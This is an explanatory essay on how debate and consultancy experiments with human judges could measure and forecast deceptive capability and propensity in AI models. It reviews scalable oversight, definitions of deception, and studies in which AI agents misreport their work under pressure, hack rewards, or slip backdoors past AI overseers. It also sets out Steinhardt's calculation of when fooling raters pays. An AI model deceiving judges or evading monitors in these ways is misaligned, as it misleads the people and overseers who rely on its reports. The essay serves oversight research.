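# Measuring and predicting AI deception in debate experiments with human judges

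## How a debate experiment with human judges works

In a debate experiment, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who does not know the answer judges which is right. The experimenters know the answer, so they can mark each decision as correct or incorrect. Researchers designed these experiments to test debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and they usually report how often judges choose the correct answer. An incorrect decision may mean that an AI system persuaded the judge of something false. Researchers could therefore repeat these experiments on successive generations of models to measure deception and check forecasts of its growth.

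### Why approval stops being a safe guide

Developers of chat models rely heavily on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that score well. This works as long as people can recognise a good output. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether people can do them or judge them. People can do some tasks themselves, so a model can learn by copying them. They can judge other tasks but not do them. For example, hardly anyone could control a simulated robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it has done one. In a third group of tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find.

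If raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Raters also make systematic mistakes, which the model learns to exploit during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe how a model's score can keep rising while its answers get worse. Their judge was a weaker AI model, but they expect the same problem with a human judge who cannot evaluate the work. They could detect this only because they used mathematics problems with known answers, which they kept out of the main training runs.

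*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably in a way that stays effective after they reach broadly human-level performance. Testing this directly would require a superhuman model and an independent way to grade it. Researchers usually use "sandwiching" instead. They choose a task at which the model beats ordinary people but not experts, let the ordinary people work with the model, and use the experts or a list of correct answers only to grade the result.

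### The debate proposal and its central assumption

Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two AI agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents improve by playing against copies of themselves. Each agent has an incentive to find and point out flaws in the other's answer, so the judge need not be able to spot them unaided.

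The debate game depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper's example of counting prime numbers shows why that might be true. Suppose Alice lies about how many primes there are below a trillion, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of those counts is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again, and they repeat the process. She has to defend her lie at every step, while Bob only has to identify a false count. After about forty halvings, they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks.

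Complexity theory gives a general version of the argument, in which the judge is an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows manageably with the size of the question *q*. Alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. If an agent may propose an answer *x* for the judge to check, together they can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. The question is then whether *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts for some *x*. If there is also an opponent, *x* must hold up against every reply *y*. With polynomially many turns, optimal play can settle the problems in PSPACE, which include perfect play in any board game of polynomial length. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. It assumes that debaters always find the best move and that the judge applies *H* without error, assumptions that people don't meet.

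Whether the claim holds for human judges is an empirical question. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If a liar opens with a falsehood the judge strongly believes, the other debater may be unable to change the judge's mind. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than the judges at persuasion and deception.

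In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued for testing debate by experiment. They argued that debate amplifies both good judgment and bias in the judge. A judge who yields to good evidence reaches better answers than they could alone, whereas a strongly biased judge teaches the debaters to exploit that bias. There may be a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps, and nobody knew whether people were above it. Language models of the time could not hold a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the two debaters as well as the judge.

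Irving and Askell also list requirements for a usable question. The false answer must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. The full proof must be too long to fit into the debate. Nothing incidental, such as a long pause before a lie, should give the liar away. The experimenters must also know the true answer, even though debate is meant for questions where no one does. As a compromise, Irving and Askell proposed starting in domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. In one of their informal trials, on a point of theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater couldn't tell what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding.

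### One debate, step by step

Michael and colleagues built the experiment that most later ones copy. For example, one question about a science-fiction story is "What is Russell's greatest fear?" The correct answer is "Being lost and alone", and the experimenters might pair it with the wrong answer "Losing his mind".

1. The experimenters assign the sides at random. One debater argues for the correct answer and the other for the incorrect one, whatever either believes. Both can read the whole story. The judge can read none of it.
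2. The judge reads the question and states a probability for each answer. Since the story is fiction, this is nearly always a shrug: in 91% of debates the judge began between 45% and 55%.
3. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. A speech may run to 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotation, and the software highlights real quotations. A debater can twist what a passage means but cannot pass off an invented one as genuine.
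4. The judge replies, with questions if they like, gives new probabilities, and either stops or pays a small penalty for another round.
5. When the judge stops, the latest probabilities stand as the verdict, and everyone sees the answer key.

The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct answer, minus the penalties. A judge who puts 90% on the correct answer loses about 0.15 points, one who splits evenly loses 1, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer loses more than 3. Judges do best under this rule by reporting what they believe, so the experiment measures their confidence as well as their verdict.

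Most of the debaters in that study were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar procedure in which all the debaters were AI models. They set each debate at three rounds and each argument at 150 words, and gave the models a scratchpad that neither the judge nor the opponent could see. In an interactive variant, the judge could comment between rounds.

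Both teams took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) created to test whether models could understand long texts. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers to read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and write four-option questions about them. Two groups of readers then tried each question. The first group had 40 seconds with the text, enough to skim or search for a keyword, and then five seconds to answer. The second had as long as they wanted. A question entered the dataset if most annotators agreed on one answer and most found it unambiguous, and it counted as HARD if most of the hurried readers got it wrong. That left 6,737 questions, about half of them HARD. The question about Russell is one of the easy ones, which the debate experiments left out. Michael and colleagues kept only HARD questions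 on which every unhurried reader had chosen the answer marked correct. For the false answer, they used the wrong option that those readers most often named as the best distractor.

The answer key is therefore a consensus of careful readers, and it has faults. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters afterwards whether the marked answer was correct. The debaters rated it fully arguable in 10% of cases and wrong or probably wrong in another 3%.

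### What the comparisons isolate

If judges decide 80% of debates correctly, they might have known many of the answers beforehand, or one expert might have helped them as much as two. Experimenters run other procedures on the same questions to rule out these explanations.

In the simplest comparison condition, the judge answers alone. When the judge can't read the passage, their accuracy shows how well they do with guesswork and prior knowledge, and any improvement with debate is what the arguments added. The accuracy of judges who can read the passage is a rough upper limit for debate.

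In consultancy, a single AI expert argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it before choosing. The experimenters assign the answer so that it is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could get as much text per round as in a debate. Any difference in accuracy should then come from having an adversary. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert faces one unreliable expert who is guaranteed to be dishonest in half the sessions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

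Unlike a consultant, whose answer is assigned at random, a chatbot picks its own answer. In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose too. He reasoned that wherever truth is easier to argue for than falsehood, a consultant trained to be convincing will choose the truth, even if it would otherwise mislead the judge. He conceded that this protection disappears when the judge finds both sides equally convincing. A deceptive consultant could then argue for the wrong answer every time, rather than half the time under random assignment. One of the researchers behind the original experiments defended random assignment in a reply, arguing that if a model chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing with it. The score then wouldn't show whether the judge was supervising the model.

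Assigned consultancy measures how well a judge resists arguments for a false answer the model was told to defend, while open consultancy shows whether the judge catches the model's own mistakes. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) filtered their assigned consultancies to keep only those in which the model argued for the answer it gave when asked directly. A model that argues for a wrong answer in these cases is probably mistaken, so they are a poor test of deceit.

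### Knowing more and thinking better

Hiding the story from the judge creates an information gap, because only the debaters have read it. The worry about advanced AI concerns a capability gap, in which the judge can see all the material but still cannot follow the reasoning. Irving and colleagues openly used an information gap as a substitute for a capability gap because in 2018 few systems could reason better than people about anything worth debating.

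Hiding the story from the judge is a convenient substitute for a gap in reasoning ability, but it changes the problem. A judge who lacks only the story could settle the question by reading it, and verified quotations reveal parts of it. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, observed that if a debate on QuALITY runs long enough, the debaters end up quoting the whole story and the judge can ignore their arguments. Quotations can't close a gap in reasoning, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues separated tasks with a hidden article from tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge and debaters see the same question. Debate's advantage over the judge answering alone was much less clear on the second kind.

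Recent studies with human judges use both designs. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the information gap but takes its correct answers from detective stories. One debater accuses the real culprit, the other accuses an innocent suspect, and the judge has not read the story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) withholds no information from the judges. Its 507 participants judged arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well, such as mirror life. This is closer to a capability gap, though part of the model's advantage is still that it knows more about the topic. Because these judges already had opinions, Carro and colleagues recorded each person's answer and confidence before and after the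 debate.

### Counting verdicts for the false side

Irving and colleagues designed debate so that both agents may defend the same answer and neither has to lie. They considered it an advantage that the game does not explicitly train for deception. In their experiments, though, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, and most later experimenters have also assigned sides. Bowman and colleagues saw a benefit in this because a debater assigned the wrong answer is under pressure to find the most compelling evidence for it, so even a normally well-behaved model is likely to show how well it can mislead.

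These experiments can measure deception because the experimenter assigns the false side and can count the verdicts in its favor. In a two-answer debate, every wrong verdict is a win for the false side. In consultancy, a judge can also be wrong by disbelieving a consultant who argues for the true answer. Such errors don't belong in the count, but an overall accuracy figure mixes them with the cases where the judge believed a consultant who argued for the false answer.

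Judges sometimes side with the false answer for reasons unrelated to the debater's arguments. A judge who guesses at random between two answers will pick the false one half the time, so the number of false verdicts should be compared with the judge's unaided answers. A judge who already believed the false answer may simply have kept believing it, so a switch from the right answer to the wrong one is much better evidence that the judge was misled. The question or its marked answer can also be at fault. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates between people that their judges had got wrong and found a bad question or a plainly wrong marked answer in 13% of them.

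## What counts as deception by a debater

When a judge reaches the wrong verdict, researchers use different definitions to decide whether the debater deceived the judge. Five imaginary debaters illustrate the differences. All five argue about the same story, and each persuades the judge to accept the wrong answer.

1. The mistaken debater misread the story. It chose the wrong answer because it took it for the right one, and would have switched had it noticed.
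2. The assigned debater argues for the wrong answer because the experimenters told it to. The judge knows that one of the two debaters has the false side, but not which.
3. The quoter wants the judge to accept the wrong answer. Everything it writes is true and all its quotations are genuine, but it leaves out the passage that would change their meaning.
4. The obscurer has the same aim. It piles up accurate detail until the judge loses track of the question and goes along with it.
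5. The reward-seeker could have chosen either answer. It picked the wrong one and asserts it outright, because it expects this judge to believe it and earns a reward for winning.

Establishing what a model knows is difficult, but assume here that all of them except the mistaken debater know the right answer.

### Lying and deceiving

According to the traditional definition in James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), lying is telling another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. A statement can be a lie even if it turns out to be true or the listener doesn't believe it. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner lied, but he didn't deceive anyone about where the comrade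 was.

On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving has to succeed, but it doesn't require a false statement. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. The quoter also wins by paltering, so an experimenter who checked the quoter's statements one by one would find nothing false.

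It is harder to say whether a debater who obscures the issue with detail is deceiving the judge. Mahon reports an argument that keeping people ignorant is different from deceiving them, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga. A judge who can't follow the debate and guesses wrong may only be ignorant, while a judge convinced by the detail holds a false belief. The probabilities that Michael and colleagues collected from their judges would help distinguish these cases, since a judge who ends near 50% has not formed much of a belief about which answer is right.

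*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language models playing the social game Among Us, sorts deceptive remarks into falsification, concealment and equivocation (vague or noncommittal language). The reward-seeker falsifies and the quoter conceals. The obscurer doesn't quite equivocate, because each detail it gives may be precise.

### Defining intention by behaviour

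These definitions depend on beliefs and intentions, which are awkward to attribute to a model. Ward and colleagues (2023) therefore defined belief and intention by how an agent's choices would change in other circumstances. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates their definitions and applies them to small games.

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To test this, suppose the outcome were certain to happen anyway. If the agent would then be content with the other policy, it had been acting to bring the outcome about. An agent *S* deceives an agent *T* about a proposition *φ* when three conditions hold:

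- *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision.
- *T* believes *φ*, and *φ* is false.
- *S* does not believe *φ*.

In one of the games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller chooses whether to defend or retreat. A second player sees this choice and decides whether to attack, but gains from attacking only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the second player attacks only if it sees a retreat.

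A weak signaller therefore scores 2 by defending, whereas it would be attacked and score 1 if it retreated. If the second player could never attack, the weak signaller would retreat and score 3, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The second player does not attack, just as it would not after seeing that the signaller was strong, so by this definition it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller knows that it is weak, so all three conditions hold.

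In a debate, *φ* is the claim that the wrong answer is correct, and the decision is the verdict. By Ward's definition, a debater that argues for the wrong answer only because it wants to win deceives the judge, but one that does so only to follow its instructions does not, even if their speeches are identical. The difference is in what each would do if a verdict for the wrong answer were already certain. The debater that wants to win would have no further reason to mislead and could just as well argue honestly, while the obedient one would keep arguing for its side.

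In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make a similar distinction using the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it probably isn't acting on what the owner believes.

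Experimenters can run this kind of check on models by changing what the listener knows. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) had two open-weight models play a trading agent reporting to its manager after using an insider tip. One model's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know about it, and the other's was 13 points higher. The manager's ignorance was therefore part of the cause, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question, and it shrank to 8 points and 1 point with negatively worded questions.

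Ward's definition also separates deception from persuasion. A debater that persuades a doubtful judge of the right answer has changed the judge's decision without creating a false belief about the answer. Sahbane and colleagues found that preventing all influence can also prevent honest communication. An agent trained with no means of influencing the other player's decision became honest in the game above, but it could not learn anything in a second game, where it could score only by giving the other player information. A method that checked each new policy for deception preserved honest communication in both games.

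Deception is always about a particular proposition, so a debater arguing for the correct answer can also deceive. It might win with a misleading quotation that leaves the judge with the right answer but a false belief about the passage, and a count of wrong verdicts would not include this deception.

### Definitions without intent

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They look for a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to produce false beliefs and results from optimising for something other than truth, such as winning. They do not require the AI system to have literal beliefs or goals. One of their examples is Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed professional players into folding.

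A single debate cannot settle whether a debater is deceptive, because the pattern has to be systematic. A debater that misreads one story has made an error. If its training rewarded wins and its misreadings keep favouring whichever answer judges find plausible, Park and colleagues could call this deception even if no one has shown that the debater knew its readings were wrong.

Shkolnikov accepts this definition for classifying risks but finds it too coarse for explaining why a model misleads people, because it groups poker bluffs with models that repeat common misconceptions from their training data. The difference matters for forecasting. A model that reads better should misread fewer stories, so the mistaken debater's wins should become rarer, but it could also help the reward-seeker choose its falsehoods, so that debater's wins might become more common.

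*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) suggests three signs that an apparent error is working as a strategy: it becomes more likely when it benefits the model, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what the listener believes and does. An experimenter could look for all three across a series of debates without first deciding what the model intended.

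*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft method for auditing AI systems, leaves out intent because the people or models scoring a conversation have only the transcript and some reference materials, and intent can't be identified from a transcript alone. They score "material conversational misrepresentation" instead. A system misrepresents something if it commits itself to a claim that conflicts with the reference materials, or claims more certainty than they support. The misrepresentation is material if correcting it would plausibly change the user's understanding or decision.

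The rubric counts false statements, invented sources and misleading omissions as deception. It exempts trivial errors, incomplete statements that leave no false impression, and clearly signalled fiction or role-play. A transcript can fail even if the user did not believe the claim. A debater that gets the story wrong by mistake also fails, because it had the text in front of it.

Even with intent left out of the definition, scorers disagreed about what counted as deception. Fogliato and colleagues had three AI models score the same 120 conversations that GPT-5.5 had taken part in. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 80% of them, GPT-5.5 passed 82% and Grok 4.3 passed 95%. Opus and GPT-5.5 had similar pass rates, but of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10. When the researchers compared three systems, the choice of scorer also changed which looked most honest. One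 system ranked first when GPT-5.5 was the scorer and last when Grok was.

### The five debaters compared

| Debater | Lying, traditional definition | Deceiving, traditional definition | Ward's definition | Park and colleagues | Fogliato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | No | No | No | Only if such errors form a pattern that helps it win | Yes |
| Assigned | Yes, though some philosophers would exempt it | Yes, if it aims to convince the judge | Yes, if it argues in order to win | Yes, as a pattern | Unclear, because signalled role-play is exempt |
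| Quoter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a pattern | Yes |
| Obscurer | No | Only if the judge ends up convinced, not just lost | Yes | Yes, as a pattern | Only if the detail creates a false impression |
| Reward-seeker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a pattern | Yes |

The obscurer clearly counts as deceptive under Ward's definition because a judge who guesses the wrong answer acts the same way as one who believes it. This holds only if the judge gives a verdict and nothing else. If the judge also states a probability, a guess can be distinguished from a belief.

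Every definition counts the reward-seeker. Most debate experiments, however, use assigned debaters, about whom there is much less agreement.

### Whether an assigned debater deceives

The main objection to counting assigned debaters as deceptive is that the judge knows from the rules that one side is false and has agreed to hear falsehoods, so the debater betrays no trust. Several definitions of lying support this objection. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whose view Mahon discusses, holds that a liar must implicitly guarantee that the statement is true. On his view, two hardened negotiators who each say "that is the highest I can go" are not lying, because neither offers such a guarantee or expects the other to rely on one. Grotius held that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly consented to hearing untruths.

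A related objection is that the aim to deceive may come from a model's instructions rather than from the model. Shkolnikov compares a model to a person who is told to read out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. Smith and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character has any intent to deceive or is just following instructions in a fictional setting.

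The argument from consent works better against the charge of lying than against that of deceiving. The negotiators discount each other's statements, so neither is misled. A debate judge knows that one debater is arguing for a falsehood but has to work out which. If the judge finishes 90% confident in the wrong answer, they hold a false belief that the debater worked to produce. Their earlier consent doesn't change this, just as poker players who agree to be bluffed can still be fooled.

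The comparison with a script also overlooks that experimenters give the debater a side but don't write its arguments. The debater decides what to quote, what to omit and how to answer its opponent. Another of Shkolnikov's experiments suggests that this contribution is substantial. When the prompt gave the trading agent only a goal and a reason to hide the tip, the two models favoured concealment much less than when the prompt also spelled out the tactic, by about 48 percentage points in one model and 24 in the other. A debater that is assigned only a side and produces an effective misleading argument has therefore supplied the tactics itself.

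The objection is right, though, that an assigned debater's win is no evidence of whether the model would mislead anyone unasked. The win does show that the model can make a judge believe something false when it tries. That ability is worth measuring because anyone could use it by instructing the model to deceive, and the model could use it too if it ever had a reason to.

### Capability and propensity

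Deceptive capability is how well a model can make a judge believe something false when it tries to. Deceptive propensity is how often it tries without being told to. The harm depends on both. Suppose one model succeeds in 40% of its attempts but tries in only one conversation in a thousand, while a second succeeds in 10% of its attempts but tries in one conversation in twenty. Over ten thousand conversations, the first model would mislead people about 4 times and the second about 50 times.

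Debates and consultancies in which the model is assigned an answer measure its ability to deceive. Open consultancy, in which the model picks its own answer, can reveal its tendency to deceive, but only if the experimenters can distinguish deliberately chosen wrong answers from mistakes.

Capability can also grow without any change in propensity. Shkolnikov makes this point about a study by Thilo Hagendorff, who found that newer language models did much better than older ones on tasks that required deceiving another agent. Because the prompts supplied the goal that deception would serve, the results showed that the models had become better at deceiving, but not whether they had become more inclined to do it.

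The largest recent test of propensity looks at agents carrying out professional tasks, not at debates. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, built 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both versions of a task contain the same facts, and neither tells the agent to deceive. The neutral version is routine. The induced version adds one of four conditions:

- pressure, such as an editor's warning that a missed deadline could mean replacement
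- an incentive, such as a better ranking
- an opportunity, such as a system that never checks the agent's report
- a conflict between goals, such as satisfying a client and reporting accurately

An agent deceives if it misrepresents facts that the task has shown it. For example, it may claim to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file does not exist. Showing the agent the facts helps separate deception from ignorance, although an agent could still overlook something. An AI model labelled each run as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human volunteers' labels on 97% of a sample of 100.

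For a model *M* and an inducement *c*, Xu and colleagues report the deception rate *p*(*M*, *c*) and its change from the neutral version *c*₀:

Δ*p*(*M*, *c*) = *p*(*M*, *c*) − *p*(*M*, *c*₀)

The rate of deception rose with inducements in all 27 combinations of nine models and three kinds of task, by about 42 percentage points on average. With inducements, the models deceived in 37% of coding tasks, 51% of tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, and 87% of long tasks with many steps.

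The inducements also changed which models deceived most often. On the long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of neutral runs, the second-lowest rate of the nine models, and in 99.6% of induced runs, the highest. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58% of neutral runs, the highest rate, and in 83% of induced runs, the third-lowest.

The type of task could also reverse how models ranked. With inducements, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived more often than Claude Sonnet 5 in tool tasks (81% vs. 36%) but less often in coding tasks (22% vs. 68%). General ability did not predict deception well, as models that scored higher on a comparable benchmark tended to deceive less in tool tasks but, if anything, slightly more in coding tasks.

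A single propensity figure for a model therefore means little without the conditions that produced it. A consultant in a debate experiment that earns a reward for each win is working under an incentive, and incentives were the strongest of the four inducements for eight of the nine models in the tool tasks. The model's behaviour as an ordinary assistant may not predict its behaviour when it is rewarded for winning. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether anyone believed the agents' false reports, so their rates are weak evidence of how well the models would do against a debate judge.

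A model's propensity to deceive can also distort measurements of its ability to deceive. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool tasks with a single inducement, it deceived in 58.7% of them. When they combined all four inducements, deception fell to 19.3% and outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%, apparently because the manipulation had become obvious. If experimenters openly order a model to defend a falsehood in a debate, it might likewise refuse or argue half-heartedly. Its low win rate would then reflect reluctance, and it might mislead judges far more often if something overcame that reluctance.

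## Turning deception into a number that can be predicted

In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated a probability above 50% that deception and a growing ability to plan would both lead to reward hacking in future models. A model hacks its reward when it scores well without doing the task its designers wanted. Steinhardt called a model deceptive if it misled its human supervisors and earned at least as much reward as it would have by doing the task, regardless of intent.

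He also argued that deception might appear suddenly. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6. A deceptive answer gets 6.5 if nobody notices the deception and 1 if somebody does. If *p* is the chance of getting away with it, deceiving pays only when

6.5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 6

which means that *p* must be above about 0.91. A model that could fool raters 90% of the time would never try, while one that could fool them 92% of the time would always try. Steinhardt expected a smoother rise in practice, because raters are easier to fool on some questions than on others. The threshold also depends on how harshly raters punish a lie. If they gave a detected lie 4 instead of 1, deceiving would pay from 80%.

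Models have since learned to hack rewards, as Steinhardt expected. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* used reinforcement learning to train models on five games, each with a deliberate loophole, and the models consistently learned to exploit the loopholes. In an experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, with an AI model as the judge, a model's score rose during training while its answers got worse. But neither experiment showed that models became better at deceiving people or tested for the sudden jump.

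Steinhardt's forecast also has no deadline and doesn't say how much deception would count, so it could be confirmed but never proven wrong.

### What a forecast has to fix

Experimenters could run consultancies on a fixed set of 500 questions, with newly recruited judges who have not read the stories. A testable forecast might be that judges will accept the false answer at least 10 percentage points more often when the best public model of December 2027 argues for it than when the best public model of December 2026 does. A smaller rise would refute the forecast.

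The questions have to stay the same because some falsehoods are much easier to defend than others. Irving and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a small experiment in which two programs debated which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge, an image classifier, received only the six pixels that the programs revealed. Successful lies clustered on a few digits, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. A test set with more 4s and 5s would have raised the liar's win rate even if the liar had been no better at lying.

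The liar's win rate also depends on the rules. The liar won 11% of the games when it had to name its false digit in advance, and 26% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

Judges change with experience. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran an experiment much like consultancy. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade. For each question, the experimenters told the persuader whether to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders did not. If experimenters tested an old model on fresh judges and a new model on the same judges a month later, they might therefore underestimate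 the new model.

A forecaster also has to state how hard the experimenters will try to get each model's best performance. Irving and Askell warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters could conclude that honesty wins, even though more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. An experiment with a carelessly prompted model could make the same mistake.

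### Choosing a scale for stronger models

"Stronger" can refer to several scales, and a trend on one need not appear on another.

Release date is the easiest predictor to record and the most useful to anyone planning ahead, but it combines the effects of everything that changed between two models, including how readily they argue for falsehoods. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is closer to a cause, but developers don't always publish it, and two models with equal compute may have had very different training. Counting training steps within a single run avoids most of these differences. This is useful for studying how training against a judge changes a model, but much less useful for predicting how the next generation will behave.

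Skill ratings are the remaining option. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating such that the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used it for contests between an AI overseer with rating *E*<sub>G</sub> and an AI trying to evade oversight with rating *E*<sub>H</sub>. The overseer's chance of winning is

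*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. As their measure of general ability, they took ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may partly reflect what people like. That is awkward for a forecast about deceiving people, since a model that is good at winning over voters may be good at winning over judges for the same reason.

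A success rate can also rise without any improvement in deception. In one of their contests, a model had to put a backdoor, a piece of malicious behaviour, in a computer program without the overseer noticing. Stronger models won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models. A debate experiment could mislead in the same way if weaker models often refused to argue for the false side or lost track of the story.

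### Three forecasts

Irving and colleagues claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This suggests that the honest debater's advantage will grow as both debaters improve, because the honest one should get better at finding flaws and the liar should have fewer ways to hide them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues measured this truth advantage by giving each debater two Elo ratings, one for arguing for the correct answer and one for arguing for the incorrect answer, and subtracting the second from the first. The forecast fails if the difference shrinks as the debaters' overall rating rises.

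The opposite forecast is that the false side will win more often. Steinhardt gave reasons to expect this. With more human feedback, models can learn raters' blind spots, and in longer conversations they can work out what a particular person believes and tailor their arguments to it. An honest debater could use the same knowledge, though, so the forecast also assumes that it helps the false side more. It might, because a liar who can choose the lie will pick the one the judge finds most plausible, while an honest debater has to defend the truth. Experiments that assign the false answer remove much of that freedom and so may understate the effect. A steady or falling win rate for the false side would count against this forecast.

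Irving and Askell's idea of a threshold of judging ability leads to a forecast in which the false side gains only once the debaters are far enough ahead of the judge. They called the threshold only an intuition, and noted that it might differ greatly between questions or be a wide zone instead of a line. For a given judge, the forecast could look like this, where *g* is the capability gap and *F* is how often the false side succeeds:

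*F*(*g*) = *F*₀ for *g* ≤ *g*\*, and *F*₀ + *b*(*g* − *g*\*) for *g* > *g*\*

Engels and colleagues fit a similar bent line to their contests, with a flat stretch where models are too weak to play, a slope, and another flat stretch where more intelligence no longer helps. (In their debates, which had AI judges, the debaters' ratings hardly changed as general ability rose.)

Good results with today's models can't refute the threshold forecast, because it also predicts good results below *g*\*. The forecast can be proven wrong only if the forecaster names *g*\* in advance. Otherwise, whenever the false side fails to gain, the forecaster can say the gap was still too small.

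### What judges accept

The simplest proxy for deceptive capability comes from consultancies in which the consultant argues for the false answer. The false-acceptance rate *F* is the share of these in which the judge accepts that answer. Its counterpart *H* is the share of true-side consultancies in which the judge accepts the true answer. If experimenters assign the sides equally often, the judge's accuracy is

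accuracy = (*H* + 1 − *F*) / 2

*F* and *H* come from different sessions, so either can change without the other. If a judge believes every consultant, *H* = *F* = 1, and if a judge believes none, *H* = *F* = 0. In both cases, the judge is right half the time.

In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quiz, people chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude was more convincing in both cases, but its lead was larger for wrong answers. If persuaders argued for right and wrong answers equally often, people would answer correctly 71.5% of the time with Claude and 74.9% with a human persuader.

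Debate gives only one independent rate, the judge's accuracy. The false side wins whenever the judge is wrong, so its win rate is 1 − accuracy, and the true side's win rate equals accuracy.

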